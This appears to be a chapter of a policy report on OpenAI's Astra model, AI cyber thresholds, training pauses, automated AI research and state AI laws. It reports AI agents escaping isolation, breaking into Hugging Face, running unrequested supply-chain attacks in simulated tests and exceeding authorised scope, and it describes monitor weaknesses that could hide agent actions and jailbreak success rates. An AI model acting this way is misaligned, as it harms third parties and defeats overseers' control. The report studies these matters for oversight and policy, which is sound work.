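OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. OpenAI acted before it knew whether Astra had crossed the threshold, as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4.

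OpenAI had also halted work because of the Hugging Face break-in. It first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then decided case by case what could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned run and a significant amount of Astra work were still on hold. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations had continued throughout.

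OpenAI used the time partly to extend its monitoring, which had not covered all training and internal use of models with tools. Classifiers now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent could therefore keep running for about an hour after detection. That is much shorter than the eight days OpenAI took to start shutting down the test in July, but it may still be long enough for the agent to do lasting damage. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covers.

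OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new requirements in place, and declared Astra Critical four days later. As evidence, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in expert-led assessments Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra combined these flaws to break out of the browser's protections and, separately, to gain full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account.

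Astra also scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. The model might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two zero-days it discovered during the test.

One browser and one operating system are a small sample of "many" critical systems, so OpenAI could have argued that Astra was still only High to avoid the stricter rules. Its decision to apply the higher rating is some evidence that it took the threshold seriously.

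The staged release began on 3 September. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue access programme. It also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more often. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

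That cuts the share of attempts that succeed from 41 to 8.5 per cent, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one answer about 59 per cent of the time. OpenAI therefore also relies on classifiers and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may wrongly flag legitimate users' harmless activity, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. People using ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but a flagged task running through the API, the interface for other companies' software, stops.

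### Does Astra stay within its limits?

OpenAI prepared both for misuse of Astra and for harmful actions by the model that nobody had authorised. To test for the second, it used the hardest ExploitGym tasks, the kind its agents had been attempting when they attacked Hugging Face. It added "honeypots", tempting targets that let a model attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task.

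Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56 per cent of tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately. In another test, an automated reviewer blocked an action, and Astra never tried to get around the block. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best kept to its developers' intentions.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute seem to contradict this. The institute ran a pre-release version of Astra in a completely simulated environment, with OpenAI's hacking classifiers switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the model's assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated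 supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

How reliable the gap is depends on the number of runs. With 48 runs per model, for example, the shares would correspond to 14 attacks and 3, and chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than 1% of the time. With 16 runs per model, they would correspond to about 5 and 1, a difference that could easily be due to luck.

Even if the gap is real, it may reflect Astra's greater skill rather than a greater willingness to attack, because the institute's figures count completed attacks, not attempts. If GPT-5.6 Sol had tried in 30 per cent of runs and succeeded in a fifth of those, it would have completed the attack in 6 per cent of runs. Astra could have tried no more often and nearly always succeeded. Skill mattered less in OpenAI's honeypot test, which counted attempts. Astra made none in that test but must have made some in the institute's,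 which suggests that its restraint depends on the situation. OpenAI's test closely resembled an incident the company had just studied, and a model may behave well in familiar situations but not in others.

The institute's result indicates how much Astra's protections have to prevent. It does not estimate how often the released product attacks anyone, because customers get Astra with classifiers and with monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions, and most give it tasks unrelated to hacking. If the protections stopped 99 per cent of attacks like those in the test, Astra would still complete one in about 0.3 per cent of comparable runs. The unprotected rate matters most if someone steals the model's parameters, or if the model runs inside the company without the usual protections.

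### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had to stop again less than three weeks after the release began, because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, and resumed both 11 days later, on 1 October. It disclosed this on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

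During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped isolation and reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services. OpenAI repaired these before training resumed. It said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a harder route.

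The agents' tests also helped other companies by leading OpenAI to a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool built into popular web software. The flaw could let attackers run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the mistake in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

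Monitoring is one of the main protections OpenAI relies on if a model ignores its limits. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring that they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

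OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, three days before training resumed, argues for a stricter rule under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework for the new practices, so it had probably not finished a safety case by 1 October. In November it said it had introduced safety cases and now trained frontier models with no live internet access.

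OpenAI also held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model to the public in October, but shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters as *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still cited the model as an example of one the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

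GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly failed because of what it was inclined to do, whereas the thresholds in OpenAI's framework measure what a model can do. GPT-6 Astra had already reached the highest cyber level, so a capability threshold gave OpenAI no further reason to treat the two models differently.

### Can a company bind itself?

Whether OpenAI kept its promise in August depends on how one reads the promise. Read literally, it required OpenAI to halt development only until it had specified Critical safeguards, and OpenAI did not have to publish them or get anyone's approval. OpenAI set new requirements during August, restarted the large run once they were in place, and then rated Astra Critical, none of which clearly breaks the rule.

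On a stricter reading, all development of Astra should have stopped on 7 August. The framework calls for extreme caution, with extra safeguards during development, for models that have reached Critical or are forecast to. OpenAI continued with work that met its new requirements. In April 2025 it had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it appears not to have published a new version before it rated Astra. The public therefore had no agreed Critical standard to check the safeguards against, only the company's descriptions of what it had done.

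OpenAI also judges its own compliance. An internal group of safety leaders reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The company's leadership can reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI brings in outside testers when it thinks a release warrants them. Regulators may eventually have more say, because the framework OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties covers severe harm from developing and storing models as well as from releasing them.

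OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker protections. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions would make it difficult to lower safeguards quietly, though OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

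Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A serious argument for such a condition is that a developer that stops alone may hand its lead to less careful rivals, leaving the world no safer. But the condition removes the promise when competition is closest, which is also when developers are most tempted to cut corners. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview on one of the British cyber ranges within about a month, so a significant lead may be rare. OpenAI's exception at least applies only after a rival has developed or released a dangerous model with weaker protections.

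Anthropic's conduct since then shows that a company can stop without a written promise to do so. It halted its hacking tests and some of its training that summer, about five months after dropping the promise. But Anthropic was responding to incidents that had already happened, whereas a threshold is meant to make a developer act before an incident happens.

Neither OpenAI's rule nor its vagueness is unusual. METR lists conditions for halting development among the common elements of company safety policies, and a December 2025 study that graded company frameworks found that few of their thresholds were quantitative. In OpenAI's framework, the Critical threshold for self-improvement includes a measurable speed of progress, but the one for hacking contains no number.

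A company could still avoid crossing a numerical threshold. If OpenAI had defined Critical as finding zero-days in ten hardened systems, for instance, it could have stopped testing after nine. A vague threshold let OpenAI act early out of caution, but a careless company could use the same vagueness to delay. The blogger thezvi made a similar point about the framework's first version in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. He was glad that it existed but wrote that it relied on OpenAI honouring its spirit, and he thought its Critical thresholds were too high.

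### What the threshold changed

Supporters of such thresholds can say this one worked, because OpenAI publicly rated its own model Critical, delayed parts of the model's development and release, and kept its most dangerous functions from ordinary customers. Critics can answer that the company still built and sold a model with that rating, less than four weeks after first suspecting the model might warrant it. Both descriptions are accurate, but the threshold's effect depends on how much of this would have happened without it.

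| What OpenAI held back in 2026 | Until when | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | two weeks | the Hugging Face break-in |
| The largest reinforcement learning run | 28 August | the break-in and Astra's possible rating |
| Astra work below the new security standard | partly still paused on 18 August | Astra's possible rating |
| Astra's strongest hacking functions | limited at release, with wider access planned | the Critical rating |
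| Frontier training and internal use | 1 October | a research model's internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | still held back on 18 November | behaviour in internal tests |

The threshold probably mattered most for OpenAI's August pause in Astra work and for the limits on hacking functions. Both might have happened in some form without it, since OpenAI had strengthened its cyber safeguards with each release since February, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in a similar way. The break-in alone would probably have led to the two-week pause. The last two halts followed from how particular models behaved, which the threshold does not measure.

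OpenAI promised to have sufficient safeguards before building or selling a Critical model, not to refrain from doing either, so the sale alone does not show that the threshold failed. Outsiders can tell whether a model was released much more easily than they can judge whether its safeguards were sufficient. Those who object to the sale are really objecting to the promise itself, which lets a developer proceed with any capability once it is satisfied with its own protections.

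The delay was also too short to be a severe test. OpenAI spent some time and computing power on safeguards that were ready within four weeks, but it probably didn't lose its position in the market. The test would be harder if the safeguards took a year and a rival was about to release a similar model. GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer to that, since by 18 November OpenAI had held it back for at least seven weeks, although customers could still buy the original Astra.

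## AI systems that do AI research, and the limits proposed for them

OpenAI took about four weeks to prepare its safeguards for Astra. That is a short time when people design each new model, but AI research could advance a great deal in four weeks if AI systems did most of the work. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what its current models had done.

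### From assistant to successor

In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, compares recursive self-improvement to a family line in which each AI system creates a better "child". Each generation might also revise what counts as "better", so later ones could differ greatly from the first. The difficulty of defining "better" also makes the process hard to start.

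Most use of AI in AI development is more ordinary. @IT's *AI開発の進化なのに人類滅亡にもつながり得る「再帰的自己改善」とは* describes three stages. In the first, models write code, analyse results and suggest improvements, while people set the goals and check the work. In the second, models run whole cycles of research, using the results of one experiment to design the next. Anthropic came close to this in 2026, when nine copies of Claude spent five days proposing and testing ideas for making AI safer, though people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. In the third, AI systems also decide what to work on, and each improved system develops the next.

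The RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that no disclosed AI system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

Which work needs special rules depends partly on where ordinary use ends. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* (Institute for Security and Technology, December 2026), Jackson asks how to tell routine development from true self-improvement and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes "weak" recursion, in which a technology is a key input to its own production, from "strong" recursion. The essayist supports laws to keep people in practical control of AI development, but objects to treating every use of AI to improve AI as dangerous.

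Even full automation would not guarantee runaway progress. Progress would accelerate only if each new model sped up research by a larger factor than the work needed for its successor grew. If a model makes research 1.5 times as fast but its successor takes twice as much research, the successor takes a third longer to build, and progress slows. If the successor takes only 1.2 times as much research, it arrives in 80 per cent of the time. At that rate, if the first generation took 12 months, the next two would take 9.6 and 7.7 months, and any number of generations would take less than 60 months in total. In practice, a shortage of computing power or data would end the process at some point.

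### Three companies' thresholds

OpenAI's 2025 framework sets two thresholds for self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this is sustained progress at five times the 2024 pace.

Anthropic's threshold is lower. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that it can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of improvement, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.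 An expected doubling counts, even if Anthropic has not yet observed one.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework defines the danger as the misuse of models that can accelerate AI progress, which could lead to the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models". By contrast, a doubling in the pace of AI progress could meet Anthropic's threshold without any misuse, though it would fall well short of the fivefold increase OpenAI looks for.

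### Counting code and research tasks

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to its systems by May 2026. It also says that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* cites the 80 and 26 per cent figures as reasons to rethink human oversight, but neither figure measures speed.

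The code figure counts lines by who wrote them, regardless of their importance, so thousands of lines of routine software count for more than a short change that greatly improves training. Anthropic's own models rated the work for the other figure, where "leads" still means working under human supervision.

OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI made these measurements itself. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting by developers of how much research they automate, how much computing power they give to AI-directed experiments, or how many improvements began as ideas from AI.

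AI can do a large share of the work without making the whole much faster. If AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*). With *s* = 0.26 and *k* = 10, that is about 1.3. Even if AI did its 26 per cent instantly, the factor would be only 1.35. This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because Anthropic's 26 per cent is not a share of working time.

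| Share of the work that AI does ten times as fast | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 5.3 |
| 99% | 9.2 |

Automating AI research speeds it up only a little until AI does nearly all the work, because the remaining human tasks and the wait for experiments still take time. After that, the speed rises quickly. A company that went from 90 to 99 per cent automation would gain more speed than it had from automating the first 80 per cent, so a slow start is poor evidence that later progress will be slow.

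### Anthropic's doubling

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and did not think the evidence adequately supported the conclusion. METR objected to a small, poorly framed staff survey and to an argument that overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR read the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

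METR also carried out a longer investigation at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR interviewed staff and had access to data on training and computing power and to the results of unreleased models. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

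METR attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. If the pace has doubled and this estimate is right, Anthropic would still be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. Critics cited in *Iron Makes Iron* think growing spending on computing power explains much of Anthropic's progress.

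There are other reasons to treat the doubling with caution. The index measures tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A new kind of model can speed up progress even if no AI system did the research behind it.

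Staff estimates seem to show a much larger effect. In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR regards these polls as very weak evidence. Both figures could still be right, because a twelvefold gain on 55 per cent of the work would double the overall speed.

Anthropic said in an amended share prospectus on 2 November that it might "imminently" meet its threshold. On 9 November, it reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. In a second filing the next day, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's expected pace.

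A company about to sell shares can benefit from appearing to make fast progress, but it also takes a legal risk if it misleads investors. METR's similar estimate makes the doubling more credible than Anthropic's claim alone would. However, outsiders cannot check the forecasts behind the company's decision. Anthropic has not said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them.

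METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come near full automation by the end of that year. That projection depends on a trend that began only in 2026. The last few per cent of the work may also be the hardest to automate, and the formula's result depends heavily on them.

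### Dangerous abilities before release

Faster AI research matters for cyber and biological risks because a developer can have a dangerous model well before the public does. METR's estimate includes unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, whose training ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. An earlier estimate that left out the newest models put the acceleration at 1.7, so people who see only public models may underestimate the pace.

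A test before release comes too late to prevent harm inside the company. If research moves twice as fast, six months of internal use covers as much progress as a year did before. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) warned that government institutes in the United States and Britain tested models only before external release and had no way to track models used internally.

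When AI systems do AI research, their hacking ability is likely to grow fastest, because computers can check the results. They can also improve at the written parts of biology, but only a laboratory can show whether an experiment works, which slows learning. Self-improvement that runs entirely on computers therefore poses a more immediate risk of a new cyberweapon than of a new pathogen. It could still shorten the time before a model can replace the rare experts that Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns.

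AI systems that do research can reach a company's most sensitive code, data and models, so Sarma and colleagues compare them to insiders. An attacker who took control of such a system could subtly influence how the company builds later ones. An agent with aims of its own could do the same by inserting bad training data or falsifying a safety experiment. In July, OpenAI's agents gained full control of a group of the company's research computers, though nothing suggests that they were trying to influence a later model.

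Theft would also become more serious. Clymer and colleagues note that thieves who stole a model able to do AI research could use it to build stronger ones without recruiting researchers. Keeping a model from the public does not remove this danger or the danger from insiders. In November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), but its own researchers can still use them.

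### What each safeguard would stop

*Bare Minimum Mitigations* proposes four measures from a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. Two concern research automation. Staff at an AI company should understand how it trains and tests its models, even when AI agents do much of the work, and the company should be able to detect agents that misuse its computing power. These measures should be ready by the time giving up its AI agents would reduce the company's productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers.

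Anthropic may already be near the point where giving up AI would slow it as much as laying off half its researchers. On METR's figures, giving up AI would cut its pace by 40 per cent, from about 2 to 1.2. Laying off half the researchers would cut it by 50 per cent if progress depended only on their labour, and by less if it also depends on computing power. The comparison is rough because productivity is not the same as the pace of improvement.

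The other two measures concern AI that could, within about a year, give itself or another system the ability to kill tens of millions of people. It could do this with help from only a handful of people with general technical skills and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. Before AI reaches that point, developers should be ready to tell their governments promptly about catastrophic risks, including those from internal models. They should also be able to stop well-funded thieves, dishonest staff and the AI systems themselves from taking critical software. Clymer and colleagues consider it speculative whether AI will ever improve this rapidly.

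Other proposals concern what a company must do before it continues, and how fast it may go.

| Safeguard | What it would prevent or limit | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who understand training and testing | sabotage of training or safety research | agents produce more work than people can follow |
| Detection of misused computing power | secret training runs or weapons research | agents disguise the work |
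| Prompt disclosure to governments | dangerous abilities that no official knows about | officials lack the power to act |
| Security against theft | copying of the model by outsiders, staff or agents | protections take years to build |
| Safety case before training continues | training that relies on unchecked assumptions | the evidence is wrong or missing |
| Embedded outside evaluators | mistaken or selective claims by the company | the company withholds evidence |
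| Required human decisions | gradual transfer of control to AI | people approve what they do not understand |
| Limits on pace | new models arriving faster than people can study them | rivals continue, or the limit is too vague |

Anthropic has started on several of these. Under its policy, it plans to record critical development work and use AI to look for threats from people and AI systems inside the company. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. That number could reflect thorough repairs, poor earlier security, or both. Clymer and colleagues estimated in 2025 that most such safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so developers that started then would not be ready before 2027.

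### Safety cases, evaluators and human approval

Under a safety case for training, a developer would have to justify its safety assumptions before continuing. For example, OpenAI might have to show that agents cannot reach the internet, that monitors would detect an attempt, and that staff could stop it in time. If OpenAI had been required to defend these points before resuming its tests in July, someone might have connected the overload of an internal service with the agents that another team had seen reaching the internet in May.

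It would have helped only if the people writing the safety case had known what the other team saw. AI systems could search a company's records for such evidence, but they might miss or conceal it. Clymer and colleagues say developers should not rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust the AI. This advice is hard to follow when there is too much evidence for people to read. The Hugging Face inquiry faced this problem and relied on one of the models under investigation.

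Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI companies must slow down so that safety work can keep up. He also proposed that they accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* compares this arrangement to bank supervision. METR's separate work at Anthropic shows the value and limits of access. Its reviewers found that the public version of the August risk report understated the acceleration, which readers of that version could not have known. But Anthropic could redact anything in METR's later report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

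Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in remarks carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing what drives the speed-up would harm the company commercially and give others a roadmap for going faster. The concern about a roadmap is serious, but it does not justify hiding the evidence from a regulator that can keep secrets. An evaluator would have more influence if it could send such a regulator the full findings. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena them.

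A rule requiring human decisions is hard to define. In 2024 an international group of scientists proposed that no AI system should improve itself or another without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues object that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval. If AI agents proposed 5,000 changes a day and each careful review took half an hour, a company would need more than 300 full-time reviewers. People might then approve changes without reading them properly.

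A more workable rule could require human approval only for a few decisions, such as starting a large training run, changing what a model is rewarded for, or giving agents access to new systems. A named person would have to understand each decision and take responsibility for it. The National Law Review article suggests financial regulation as a model, because it has long required firms to name supervisors for their automated systems. Such a rule would keep people in charge of the main decisions, but a harmful change could still get through among the thousands that nobody reviewed.

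### A speed limit on the loop

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would directly address the use of AI to build more capable AI. Companies would assess risks when they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it. Authorities could block training or use if the risk was unacceptable. A model much more capable than earlier ones could not help build the next generation for 60 to 90 days, except through safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

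Anthropic is trying a shorter version, which bars such a model from research on its successors for 14 days after its training ends (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay and that it could last longer.

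A waiting period limits how often AI systems can build their successors. Even if training took no time, a fully automated developer could go through at most about four generations a year with a 90-day wait, or 26 with a 14-day wait. Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training one or two months apart, so a 14-day wait may give researchers a little time to study a model without slowing development much. A 90-day wait would last until about the time the next model was finished.

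However, the developer could keep using its previous model during the wait, so only the extra help from the new model would be delayed. If the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one would raise it to 2.2 times the unaided speed, a 90-day wait sets research back by about eight days. The setback would be far larger if a new model brought a sudden jump in ability, which is when people would most need time to study it.

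*OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also supports coordinated slowdowns, combined with better safeguards, when developers need more confidence in those safeguards. He says voluntary frameworks may eventually have to become widely mandated standards.

### Verification, competition and vagueness

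Outsiders would find it hard to verify a waiting period. Large training runs need chips and electricity, which leave physical evidence, but a model can give a researcher a useful idea in one short conversation. Amodei nevertheless prefers limits based on ability over caps on computing power. Embedded evaluators could check a company's records of how it used each model, but they could not inspect a foreign developer that refused to admit them. An agreement between countries would therefore be harder to enforce than a rule for American companies.

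Competition is the more immediate difficulty. Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and their lead over Chinese companies is seldom longer than six to 12 months. Six weeks would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. Google does not appear to have slowed down, since it released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot commit alone to the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry.

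Amodei replies that the law should bind every frontier developer and that export controls on chips should preserve the American lead. He opposes stopping altogether, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build more powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi finds this inadequate. He objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in return for standards that he considers much too low. A delay of a few months would not be enough if the danger is as great as thezvi believes, but if it is smaller, a binding delay might still give safety researchers useful time without giving up the American lead.

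The proposals are also vague. Amodei does not specify how capable a model must be to justify blocking it, and leaves that to an agency. A company could divide one large advance into several small ones, each below the limit, or label work on making a model more capable as safety research. An agency could respond by measuring total progress over several months and letting evaluators decide which work qualifies for the safety research exemption.

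Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks such an agency would itself be a weakness. In remarks reported by Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei explains how to align AI but not how to align the officials with power over it. He also says large companies would write the rules to keep competitors out. Limiting the law to frontier developers would spare smaller companies the cost of compliance until they approached the frontier, but it would not prevent the largest companies from influencing the standards. The agency could reduce that influence by publishing the reasons for its decisions and letting companies appeal them.

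*Iron Makes Iron* raises an objection that is harder to answer. Amodei's proposal is meant for full self-improvement without people, but its waiting period would also cover ordinary research in which people use a new model as an assistant. A narrower rule could require a wait only when AI runs most of the development. By then, according to the formula, the pace of progress could be rising very quickly, and the company would have little time to agree with anyone else that it had reached that threshold.

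## Which harms laws and bills name, and what they require

Amodei's waiting period would need a new law, because the laws that already cover frontier developers do not limit the pace of research. They mostly require developers to plan for catastrophes, publish their plans and report accidents.

### California: 50 people or $1 billion

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 116 days to do that many. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

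The law is concerned with "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
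- evaded the control of its developer or user

The definition covers a model that helps a person make a weapon, but it covers a cyberattack only if nobody was meaningfully overseeing the model. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, people chose the targets and approved the main steps, so a similar attack might fall outside this part of the definition even if it caused $1 billion in damage.

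The definition also excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This turns the argument about search engines and textbooks into a rule. The exclusion protects a developer whose model repeats a textbook, but probably not one whose model tells a user why the textbook's procedure keeps failing.

California's harm threshold is lower than those developers and researchers have used. Karnofsky looked for catastrophes costing at least $10 billion, and OpenAI's framework refers to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

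Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks and review it every year. Before releasing a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* adds that developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger.

California's SB 53 does not require an outside audit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions to learn of violations. In its findings, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature also acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

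### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and she signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. The amendments align the act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the act's definition of catastrophic risk uses the same numerical thresholds as California's.

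New York sets a shorter deadline, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also puts the Department of Financial Services in charge and lets it write further rules. Large developers must send the department a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections, and reduced the fines.

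California's law and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* use the same sentence in their findings to acknowledge that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

Illinois has enacted its own safeguards in SB 315. Democrats in Congress have largely resisted federal bills that would weaken the three states' laws, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

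### The European code

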